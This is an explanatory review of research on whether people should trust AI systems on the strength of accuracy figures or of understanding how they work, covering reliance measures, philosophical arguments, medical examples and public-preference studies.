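# Building trust in AI systems with accuracy evidence instead of understanding

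## Trust, reliance and accuracy

A person photographs a mole with a phone, and an app classifies the mole as harmless. A note under the result gives the system's accuracy in tests as 90%. The person cannot inspect the system and probably has no medical training, but still has to decide whether to see a doctor. Loan officers, border guards and programmers face similar decisions when they get an answer from an artificial intelligence (AI) system and know only how often the system tends to be right. Psychologists and computer scientists study these decisions, mostly in experiments where a person looks at a question, sees the system's answer and then gives their own. They want to know whether the accuracy figure makes people trust the system, and whether that trust is justified.

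Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied almost exactly this case in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (XAI is explainable AI, systems that show something of how they reach an answer). They recruited 418 people in the UK and showed each of them 15 answers from a program that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each image came with a melanoma score, a second score for how closely the image resembled the program's training images, and a map of the pixels that most influenced the answer. Participants then rated how much they trusted the answer.

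Trust, in this literature, is a person's willingness to depend on a system when a mistake would have bad consequences for them. Reliance is what the person does, such as adopting the system's answer, regardless of how much trust they report. Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves to be relied on for a given task. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, stress that people can never observe trustworthiness directly. They judge it from limited cues, and a poor system can make a good impression.

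Some philosophers reject this use of the word "trust". They argue that "people trust people, not technology", because real trust assumes that the other party can have good will or honour a commitment, and a program can do neither. Ordinary speakers seem not to mind. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The definition above still applies, because being willing to depend on something at a risk does not require it to have good will.

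Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. Poorly calibrated trust can lead to over-reliance, which is following the system when it is wrong, or under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. For example, a person with a melanoma over-relies on an app if they don't see a doctor because the app classified it as harmless.

### Where an accuracy figure comes from

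Developers build a system of this kind by adjusting it until its answers match those in the training data, a large collection of examples with known answers. Success on those examples proves little, since the system may have picked up quirks of the collection. Developers therefore keep some cases out of training and test the finished system on this held-out data. Accuracy is the fraction of these cases in which the system's answer matches the known one.

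In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) used a real face recognition system that judges whether two photographs show the same person. It was right on 78 of 80 pairs. They wanted participants to see a few more mistakes, so they reversed its answer on the two pairs where it had come closest to failing. They then told participants that the system was 95% accurate, since 76 of its 80 answers were now correct. Stated accuracy is a figure like this one, which users receive from someone else. Observed accuracy is the share of correct answers that users see for themselves, which requires them to find out the right answers. The two can differ, and experiments on predicting the outcome of speed dates have compared them.

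A single percentage also merges different kinds of mistake. Suppose the mole app has answered 100 held-out cases, 20 of them melanomas:

| | System answers "melanoma" | System answers "harmless" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Harmless mole | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The system is right in 14 + 76 = 90 of the 100 cases, so its accuracy is 90%. Its sensitivity, the share of melanomas it catches, is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Machine-learning researchers call this recall. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles it clears, is 76 out of 80, or 95%. Its precision, the share of its "melanoma" answers that are correct, is 14 out of 18, or about 78%. The person in the opening example received the answer "harmless", so the second column is the relevant one for them. In that column, 76 of 82 answers are right and the other six people have cancer. Another system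 could catch all 20 melanomas, raise ten false alarms and also be 90% accurate. A system that called every mole harmless would still be 80% accurate.

### Measuring trust and reliance

The obvious way to measure trust is to ask people about it. The questionnaire in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) is typical. Participants rate six statements, among them "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI", on a seven-point scale. It is less clear what such ratings measure. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested the most widely used trust questionnaire, which dates from 2000, on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work. The answers fell on two scales, trust and distrust, rather than the single scale the questionnaire assumes, so a low score on one does not amount to a high score on the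 other. By contrast, Ventura and colleagues asked participants to rate trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy separately for every answer, and found that participants barely distinguished between them. The three ratings correlated at between .87 and .93, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Reliance is easier to observe. Most experiments borrow a design from research on human advice, in which a "judge" first answers alone, then sees what an "advisor" recommends, and then gives a final answer. Two measures come out of this, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes them as simple ratios:

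- Agreement fraction = final answers that match the system's ÷ all answers
- Switch fraction = answers that the user changed to match the system's ÷ answers on which the two first disagreed

Say a user works through 100 cases, agrees with the system from the start on 60, and switches to its answer on 10 of the remaining 40. The agreement fraction is 70%, which looks like heavy reliance, but the switch fraction is only 25%. The agreement fraction is higher because it includes the 60 cases in which the user would have given the same answer without the system. For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a third measure, the weight of advice, which is how far the user moves from their first guess toward the system's estimate. Someone who guesses 100, reads the system's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has moved half of the way.

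These measures record how much people follow a system, but not whether they were right to follow it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the 22 experiments, out of 729 search results, that did measure whether reliance was appropriate. About half of them use a pair of measures that split disagreements between user and system by who was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switched to the system's answer, among those where the user started out wrong and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the user kept their answer, among those where the user started out right and the system was wrong. Researchers have not settled on one scheme. If user and system both start out wrong and the user stays wrong, the older approach counts this as over-reliance, while the newer one excludes it because the advice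 changed nothing.

### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

Trust ratings are easy to collect but predict reliance poorly. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) gathered published correlations between people's ratings of their trust in an automated system and how much they used or followed it. The average correlation was .15, so trust ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71. A later journal article, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also reports a low correlation across people.

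Trust and reliance are still related. Patton found experiments that varied a system's reliability, and in these, trust and reliance tended to rise and fall together. A more accurate system can raise both across a group of users even if their trust ratings do little to predict which users will follow it.

Trust and reliance can differ partly because trust is an attitude, while reliance is an act that also has other causes. Everett and colleagues point to people who report trusting a system but avoid it because the stakes feel too high, and to people who call AI an untrustworthy source of moral advice but still shift their judgements after hearing it. In interviews with students, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found low trust in AI answers but high reliance on them, and the reverse for human experts, whom the students thought more knowledgeable but were less comfortable approaching.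 A Google survey of programmers found a similar split. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever*, 65% of respondents relied on AI at least a moderate amount, but only 24% had at least a lot of trust in it. Self-reports of reliance are weaker evidence than observed switching, but the gap is large.

Raees and Papangelis also point out that a user may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, and that such a rating does not show whether the user would notice a mistake. Of their 22 experiments, 20 collected some kind of rating alongside the behavioural measures. Ratings can show how people experienced a system, but researchers need to check behaviour against the right answers to tell whether people used it well.

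### A benchmark for good reliance

That check needs a standard. Take an AI system that is right 90% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time, and suppose that nothing tells the cases apart: no answer looks shakier than any other. If the user always follows the system, 90 of 100 answers are correct. If the user follows it in 80 cases picked at random and decides alone in the other 20, the expected result is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84. In general, with *f* for the share of cases in which the user follows, *a* for the system's accuracy and *u* for the user's:

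share correct = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *u*

Here each additional case in which the user follows the system adds 0.3 correct answers on average, so the best value of *f* is 1. A user who follows a 90% system 90% of the time gets 87 answers in a hundred right, three fewer than by always following it. People do sometimes behave this way, which psychologists call probability matching, and it feels like calibration. Calibrated trust in a 90% system means expecting about one answer in ten to be wrong. A user who expects this, but is right less often than the system and cannot tell which answers are wrong, does best by following it every time.

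*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013), a paper that goes back to the late 1980s, considers an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time. It assumes, realistically, that a user who studies the advice and then rejects it has less time left and is right only 40% of the time. A user who accepts half of the advice is then right 55% of the time, less than the 60% they would reach without the aid. The paper concludes that such a user should always accept or always ignore the advice, unless they have some ability to recognise when it is wrong. Even a moderate ability may not be enough. In the paper's example, a user who accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad is right 66% of the time, compared with 70% for a user who accepts all of it.

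Suppose the questions have two possible answers and the mistakes of the 90% system and the 60% user are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 54, only the system in 36, only the user in 6, and neither in 4. A user who always knew whom to believe would switch to the system's answer in 36 of the 42 disagreements and get 96 right, compared with 90 for a user who always followed the system. But a user who switched in 36 disagreements chosen at random would get only about 86 right, because some of those switches would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the more general point that users who follow a system at the same rate can get a wide range of results.

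Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned this into a formal method. Their baseline is the better of the system alone and the human alone, which is 90 in the example. Their benchmark is what a perfectly rational person could achieve by choosing between the two answers with all the information available in each case. They divide a real user's shortfall from that benchmark into a loss from following the system too often or too rarely and a loss from following it in the wrong cases. They measure both losses in payoffs, so a missed melanoma can count for more than a needless appointment.

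The method also avoids labelling the best available policy as over-reliance. A user who always follows the 90%-accurate system adopts ten wrong answers in a hundred, and a case-by-case tally counts each one as over-reliance, even though no other policy does better without further information. Guo and colleagues therefore use the term only for people who follow the system more often than the rational person would. Case-by-case counts remain useful, but a high count does not by itself show that someone trusted too much.

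By this standard, people in experiments often follow AI advice too little. Carragher and colleagues' 160 participants matched 82.2% of face pairs correctly alone and 91.3% with the system's help, but copying the system every time would have given them 95%. Beforehand, 127 of them had predicted that they would score below 95% with help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials, and participants overrode it on 30.5%. They overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials, compared with about 23% if they had overridden the AI equally often but at random. Their choice of when to disagree was therefore only slightly better than chance, and they scored about 11 points below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI.

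## Two grounds for trust: a record of results and an understanding of the workings

Always following a 90%-accurate system is a good policy only if the system will also be right about 90% of the time on the user's own cases. The user needs some reason to expect this. Evidence-based trust relies on the system's record, meaning its test results or its performance so far. Understanding-based trust relies on knowing how the system reaches its answers and finding the method sound. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough when the stakes are high, and most of their examples come from medicine.

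### Extrinsic and intrinsic trust

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call evidence-based trust "extrinsic" and understanding-based trust "intrinsic". Their account starts from a "contract", the particular behaviour the user expects, such as classifying moles correctly or treating applicants of different races alike. A system may be able to fulfil one contract but not another, and so deserve trust only for the first.

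To have intrinsic trust, the user must understand how the system really reasons, and this reasoning must match the user's prior idea of how the task should be done. Simplicity alone does not achieve this. Almost anyone can follow a small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a few yes-or-no questions, but a layperson does not know whether a tree's questions about the border and colour of a mole are the right ones. Partial understanding, however, may be enough. Someone who knows that the number of commas in a text should not affect its classification can gain some trust from learning that the system ignores commas.

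Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour. Jacovi and colleagues compare it to trust in a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses, or who graduated from a school with strict exams. They describe it as "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". A person who trusts the mole app because of its 90% score is trusting the testers to have picked suitable images and known the right answers.

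Jacovi and colleagues also separate warranted from unwarranted trust, using a thought experiment in which the developers secretly make the system worse. If the user's trust would fall, it was warranted, because the system's quality was causing it. Trust based on the system's polished design would stay the same, so it was unwarranted even if the system happened to be good. An accuracy figure supports warranted trust only if a worse system would have received a lower figure. If a company would have advertised "95% accurate" whatever the tests showed, the resulting trust is unwarranted, even if 95% is correct.

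*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in machines and between people, divides the grounds for trust into three: performance (what the system does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The mole app's 90% score describes its performance, the features it looks for in an image are part of its process, and its purpose might be to screen the public or to assist dermatologists. People also infer one from another, for example by assuming that a system with good results must use a sensible method.

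Lee and See warn that trust with a single basis can be fragile, and that trust in someone's motives is sturdier than trust in their reliability alone. They cite studies of trust between people, so this may not apply to software. Fragility also isn't always a fault, because a user who has only results to go on should trust a system less when its results get worse. But that user may also lose all trust after one unlucky mistake, which someone who understood the system better might recognise as one of the ten mistakes expected in a hundred cases.

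### The case for relying on results

The argument that a good record is enough has roughly four steps:

1. A person can have good grounds for believing an answer from a process they cannot follow, as long as the process is reliable.
2. Tests can show that a process is reliable even if nobody can explain how it works.
3. In fields such as medicine, explanations are often incomplete or wrong, so tests are the better guide.
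4. More accurate systems lead to better decisions, so choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it does harm.

The argument for trusting a system on its record of results starts from reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too, but one good cup from an unreliable machine is luck and is little evidence about the next.

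Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply a version of Goldman's theory, which they call computational reliabilism, to computer simulations. They accept that simulations are opaque because they run through far more steps than any human could check, but argue that scientists can still have good grounds for believing the results. Goldman's original theory doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require a researcher who considers a simulation reliable because it passed some check to be able to give reasons for thinking that the check works.

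Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability. One is verification and validation, which means checking that the program correctly solves its equations and that its results match measurements. Another is robustness analysis, which means looking for results that several different models share. In their example, scientists simulated an epidemic in Italy, once with individual people and once with regional populations linked by travel. The two simulations gave very similar peak times, but the share of people infected was 5% to 10% higher in the regional one. The other two sources are the past successes and failures of the techniques, and the knowledge of experts, which they consider weak evidence on its own.

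Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning, most recently in *Beyond transparency* (2025), where he argues that the grounds for believing an algorithm's output can lie outside the algorithm. The theory does not fit machine learning perfectly, because verification compares a program with the equations it is supposed to solve, and a classifier that has learned from examples has no such equations. The case for believing its output therefore depends more on validation and on experts.

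Computational reliabilism also requires much more than a high score. Durán (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, discusses a system that infers criminality from people's faces. Such a system might do well in a technical test and still count as unreliable, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality. This verdict seems right, but it requires some understanding of the system. Experts can reach it without following the computation, as long as they know what kind of evidence the system uses and whether that evidence could bear on the question. A user who has been told only that the system is 95% accurate does not know either of these things.

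Reliabilists also have to decide how to treat rare but serious errors. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, answers an objection by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argues that egregious errors should affect our view of an algorithm's reliability even if they are rare. For instance, Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Testers can partly answer the objection by giving serious mistakes more weight than minor ones. But they can only weigh mistakes that appear in the test, and an error that happens once in 10,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000.

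### Medicines that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London has made the best-known argument for the third and fourth steps. As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) recount in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, London points out that clinicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has been used as a mood stabiliser for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors used these drugs because they helped patients. Theory has sometimes badly misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved the theory. London concludes that unless a simpler system brings patients some other benefit, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

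The analogy works well against the idea that nobody should use a system they cannot explain, but it is weaker support for trusting an accuracy figure. In a drug trial, researchers give some patients the drug and others an alternative, and compare how they fare. A test on held-out data involves no treatment of patients, so it is more like showing in a laboratory that a drug has the intended chemical effect. Many drugs that pass that stage later fail in patients, and London himself notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. He therefore wants hospitals to test AI systems against current practice, with patients' health as the measure, and to use each system only for the task on which it has proved effective.

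Medicines are also more stable than software. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule from one year to the next, so old trials still apply to it. An app can change with an update, or receive photographs from a new phone camera that processes colours differently.

### Judging an expert from the outside

Lay people faced a version of this problem long before AI, since they often have to rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should decide which of several rival experts to believe. *A Paradigm for Your Thoughts*, a paper on the nature of expertise, lists the five kinds of evidence he suggests:

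- the arguments that the experts and their rivals present
- how far other experts agree
- independent evidence that someone is an expert
- signs of bias or a personal stake
- the expert's track record

A track record is attractive because a novice can sometimes check it. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. An accuracy figure also has an advantage over the reputation of most human experts, because it is based on every success and failure in a fixed set of cases.

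The mole app's results are harder to check than eclipse predictions, because the user cannot see whether a mole is cancerous. The user has to rely on a report of the app's track record, so Goldman's other questions apply to the person who compiled it. Does this person know the field? Do other specialists get similar results? Does this person earn money from a high accuracy figure? A novice can often answer the last question but may need help with the others, because recognising competence in a field takes some knowledge of it.

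Jacovi and colleagues use the term "trust by proxy" for cases where lay users rely on the opinion of experts who have examined the system. They add that the experts may not trust the system themselves in the full sense, since they may have nothing to lose if it fails. They also say that choosing a trustworthy expert is a matter of trust between people.

Experts can base their opinion of a system on an understanding of how it works or on its test results. Airline passengers can rely on evidence that planes are safe without knowing why they stay up, but engineers do know, and their understanding indirectly supports the passengers' trust. Deep neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, offer much less of this support. As Buijsman (2026) explains in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, specialists can see every calculation in such a network,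 but there are too many to survey and a single one is hard to interpret. The specialists therefore still cannot say why the network gave one answer and not another, and they too rely mostly on tests. Calls for AI that "we" can understand tend to blur the difference between experts' understanding and the public's. It may be reasonable to insist that developers be able to investigate a system's mistakes, but not to expect every patient to follow the results.

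An explanation also has to suit its audience. One that helps a programmer find a fault may mean nothing to a doctor, and one simple enough for a patient may be useless to both. Hatherley and colleagues are sceptical of post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the system has given its answer and which only approximate what the system did. If a doctor disagrees with a system's reading of a breast scan, a map of the regions that most influenced that reading gives them little reason to change their mind. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximations can improve users' working knowledge of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments can settle whether these explanations improve accuracy, but the results so far are mixed.

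### Does a more accurate system lead to better decisions?

The fourth step assumes that accuracy leads to good outcomes and that people must give up some accuracy to get a system they can understand. Hatherley and colleagues dispute both assumptions.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful items, as medical records often do, simple models can match the accuracy of neural networks after some preparation of the data. Grote and Buchholz take a related view in *Shaking up the dogma*, arguing that once developers specify where and for what they will use a system, they can either find a model that is both accurate and interpretable or see which option is better on grounds of knowledge alone. Where an equally accurate and interpretable model exists, London's objection no longer applies,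 because choosing that model doesn't make predictions worse. But nobody has shown that such a model always exists, and a hospital without one still has to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that a diagnosis helps a patient only if a clinician responds to it well. Clinicians may misread probabilities or reject a system after seeing it err, and people are more inclined to reject algorithms they find opaque. A less accurate system that doctors understand and use could therefore do more good than a more accurate one they ignore. This gives designers a practical reason to consider what doctors prefer, but it does not show that the preference is wise, and training might change it. Hatherley and colleagues say only that the less accurate system "may" produce better health, and they cite no trial in which it did.

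Buijsman develops the same idea with evidence from experiments. In one, by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. Buijsman reports that they were right 55.5% of the time without the system and 53.9% of the time with it, and that they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. These figures are hard to reconcile. If people had switched to the system's answer in a random 28% of disagreements, their accuracy should have risen by 0.28 × (86 − 55.5), or about 8.5 percentage points. For it to fall, they would have had to follow the system mostly when it was wrong, which is hard to do when the system is seldom wrong, unless the reviews contained an unusual share of its mistakes. The experiment suggests that people can fail to benefit from good advice, but it doesn't reliably show how much accuracy they lose.

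Another of Buijsman's examples contradicts the fourth step more directly. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85%-accurate system did worse than those with a 75%-accurate one, and spent less time and effort. But accurate help did improve people's answers in Carragher and colleagues' face-matching experiment. Together, these results show that we can't infer the quality of the final decisions from the accuracy of the system.

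Buijsman concludes that people who care only about outcomes should also favour explainability, because explanations make it easier to check an answer and to correct a faulty system. This part of his argument is less secure. He acknowledges that in most experiments explanations have improved decisions little or not at all. He replies that the explanations failed to produce understanding, since participants became no better at predicting what the system would do. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test, because he could discount any disappointing result in the same way. In a fair experiment, researchers would have to confirm that participants understood the system before testing whether they made better decisions.

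He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, there is no objection to it based on outcomes. His argument therefore counts against relying on the accuracy of a system tested alone, but not against relying on records in general. A trial that compared doctors' final decisions with and without the app would produce a more useful record.

### Disputing a decision

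Some objections to relying on accuracy hold regardless of outcomes. Suppose a bank turns down a loan application and tells the applicant that its system is right 95% of the time. The applicant can believe the figure and still think this decision is among the 5% that are wrong. To make that case, the applicant has to know what the decision was based on. If the bank had the wrong income on file, a list of the data it used is enough to expose the error. If the data were correct but the system drew a bad conclusion from them, Buijsman argues, the applicant needs an explanation of the reasoning.

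He draws on the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who holds that people have a right to "informed self-advocacy", meaning that they should be able to find out the rules that apply to them, plan accordingly, and hold someone to account for mistakes. A more accurate system would wrong fewer applicants, but it would not let them do these things.

Defenders of opaque systems reply that human decision-makers are opaque too. People are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. But others can still examine the reasons people give. If a loan officer says an applicant's job is insecure, the applicant can produce a permanent contract, and the officer has to answer this even if the real motive was different.

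A record of results can still support some complaints. Buijsman cites the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who points out that the distribution of a system's decisions can reveal discrimination without anyone examining how the system works. Jacovi and colleagues likewise suggest that testers could compare a system's performance for people of different races, but they caution that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness. An individual applicant also cannot learn from group comparisons whether the bank made a mistake in their case.

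Buijsman proposes using opaque systems where a human can explain the final decision without referring to the system. He describes an insurance company whose system automatically pays claims that score high enough and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI advice and can tell customers why a claim failed. The employees know that the system did not approve these claims, so they are not completely independent, but they have to find their own reasons for a rejection. In a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial, an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each scan. The system and the remaining radiologist worked separately, and a woman had further tests if either flagged her scan. This arrangement took less work and detected more cancers. In a 2025 review of the arguments about explainability in medicine, Blackman similarly concludes that there is a compelling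 case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### What a record has to show

An average accuracy justifies trust only in cases like those it was calculated from. Suppose the mole app is tested on 900 images from clinic cameras and gets 92% right, then on 100 phone photographs and gets 72% right. That makes 828 + 72 = 900 correct answers out of 1,000, so its overall accuracy is correctly reported as 90%. But a person using the app with a phone photograph should expect 72% accuracy.

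Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting a system to be correct means being able to tell its correct answers from its mistakes. They imagine a system that does no better than chance overall but is more often right about certain groups of people. A user who learns this can rely on it for those groups. This is a good point, but it makes trust too demanding. A patient who knows only that a test is right in 99% of cases like theirs has a reason to rely on it, even without knowing which cases it gets wrong. Users also don't need to understand how a system works to learn where it is more accurate, since testers can publish separate results for each group.

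For a record to justify trust, the tested cases have to resemble the user's. The testers must have the right answers, keep the test cases out of training, and report failures along with successes. The system and its surroundings must also have stayed much the same since the test. Jacovi and colleagues point out that results from everyday use are the most realistic evidence, but the right answers may be missing and nobody controls which cases come up. With a test set, developers can choose cases to probe a particular weakness, but the set may look little like everyday use.

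The measure must also fit the purpose, and for some purposes no record of accurate predictions is enough. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. More testing of the same kind would not have exposed a problem, since the predictions were correct for patients who received the usual care. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care would have denied it to asthmatic patients who needed it to survive.

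## What people choose when accuracy competes with other wishes

Asking the people affected by AI systems about one quality at a time is a poor way to learn whether they think accuracy is enough, because most people would like a system to be accurate, understandable and fair, with a competent human in charge. Researchers learn more by describing systems that are better in one respect and worse in another, and asking people which one they would choose.

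### Giving up explanations for accuracy

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven online studies with 2,475 people from the US and the UK. It called an AI explainable if someone could explain its decisions in non-technical terms. In the first study, 170 people read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that the AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that decided by itself and AI that only advised a human, but they varied a lot by use, with a median of 5 for reviewing parole cases and 2 for organising pictures. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave similar answers, rating explainability about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes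 ones.

Parole reviews differ from photo albums in many ways besides the stakes, so the researchers then varied the stakes while keeping the use the same. An AI that allocates flu vaccines, for instance, might face a mild or a deadly flu, and a plentiful or a scarce supply. Participants cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. Another 261 people rated the importance of explanations for systems with 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy. They rated explanations as only slightly less important for the more accurate systems, and the average rating stayed above 3.7 at every level.

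In the last two studies, with 112 and 1,344 participants, people had to trade accuracy against explainability. They moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. The average position was −0.36 in the smaller study and −0.32 in the larger one, where 0 means no preference and negative values favour accuracy. High stakes and scarcity moved people further towards accuracy, so they were most willing to give up explanations in the same situations in which they had said explanations mattered most. When a decision matters more, people want both accuracy and explanations more, but their wish for accuracy seems to grow faster.

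The preference was weaker than the paper's title suggests. Both averages lie only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many individual answers probably favoured explainability. One end of the slider also described an AI that was "not at all accurate", which nobody has a reason to want, and this alone could push the average towards accuracy. In the larger study, where each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, both factors had extremely small effects. Nussberger and colleagues add that defining accuracy in terms of "mistakes" may have made it sound more important.

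### Two citizens' juries

Moving a slider takes a few seconds. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied people who had five days to think. In February 2019, two citizens' juries met in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members of the public who roughly matched the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity and education. The jurors heard and questioned expert witnesses, discussed the arguments in small groups and voted anonymously on three systems:

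- System A, an expert system, was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its reasoning from start to finish.
- System B, a random forest, was as accurate as a human expert and could show which factors mattered, but not how.
- System C, a deep learning system, was more accurate than a human expert and gave no explanation.

The jurors chose a system for each of four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and a criminal justice case that involved the risk of reoffending. These are the combined votes of the two juries:

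| | System A (full explanation) | System B (partial explanation) | System C (most accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the stroke scenario, jurors argued that a fast and accurate diagnosis saves lives, and that patients don't usually get an explanation anyway. In the kidney scenario, they wanted to avoid failed transplants and wasted organs. One group compared the patient to a lottery winner and said "you just need to know that you won".

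Jurors saw less value in extra accuracy for recruitment because they doubted that there was one best person for a job. A rejected applicant could also use an explanation to do better next time. In the criminal justice scenario, some jurors doubted that AI could judge something as abstract as the potential to reoffend. They also worried that the data were biased, and thought that an explanation could help offenders change and give offenders and police something to discuss. Others preferred System C even here, because it would remove individual officers' prejudices.

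The votes may therefore depend less on the medical setting than on what an explanation would be useful for. The lottery comparison fits a patient who receives a kidney, but a patient whom the system passes over is more like the rejected job applicant and might well ask why. One juror raised this kind of concern, objecting that the data would favour people who were already in better health.

Van der Veer and colleagues also acknowledge a flaw in the comparison between scenarios. The witnesses for the medical scenarios included a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity, while the witnesses for the recruitment and criminal justice scenarios were recruiters and criminal justice experts. Jurors heard from people with a personal stake in an accurate diagnosis or match, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. The recruitment result also depends heavily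 on one jury. The two juries agreed in the medical scenarios, but in the recruitment scenario 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B, while the Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems.

### Why accuracy sometimes counts for little

A Danish survey from the same year, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021), seems to show the opposite. In this choice-based conjoint survey, 1,027 people each made 12 choices between three imaginary hospital AI systems that differed in several respects at once, with the option of rejecting all three. The researchers estimated from these choices how much each feature contributed. Whether a physician had final responsibility accounted for 46.8% of the total weight, explanations for 27.3%, testing for discrimination for 14.8%, and performance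 for only 6.6%.

These weights depend on the options in the survey. A feature gets a large weight if people strongly prefer its best version to its worst, so it gets a small one if the worst version is already good. The least accurate system in the Danish survey was as good as a physician, and the others were "somewhat" or "significantly" better. Ploug and colleagues chose these levels because they thought hospitals would not introduce a system that did worse than their doctors, and they accept that including one would probably have given performance a larger weight. They also cite a study in which industry experts chose a system for maintaining aircraft turbines. Performance had a weight of 61% in that study, and explainability 20%.

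The Danish estimates can be compared roughly with the juries' votes. The survey assigned a score to each version of a feature, and the scores add up:

- Significantly better than a physician, no explanation (like System C): 0.267 − 0.836 = −0.57
- As good as a physician, less explainable than a physician's decision (like System B): −0.319 − 0.270 = −0.59

The average Dane found these two systems almost equally attractive. The jurors preferred System C to System B by 31 votes to 5 for strokes and 33 to 2 for kidneys. The options available therefore explain only part of the difference. The jurors had also heard what a mistake would mean for a particular kind of patient, while the Danes read that one system was "significantly better", with no number or illness given. The Danes had also read in the survey's introduction that AI systems sometimes make errors or treat patients unjustly. Those who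 wanted a safeguard could choose a system for which a physician was responsible, which most people valued more than any explanation.

In more recent work from Saarland University, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people, mostly from the UK, to imagine selecting a system for an organisation (*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*). One system was 75% accurate and fully transparent, another 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third 95% accurate and not transparent at all. Each participant chose for one setting: an eye disease, hiring, credit scoring or a rehabilitation programme for offenders.

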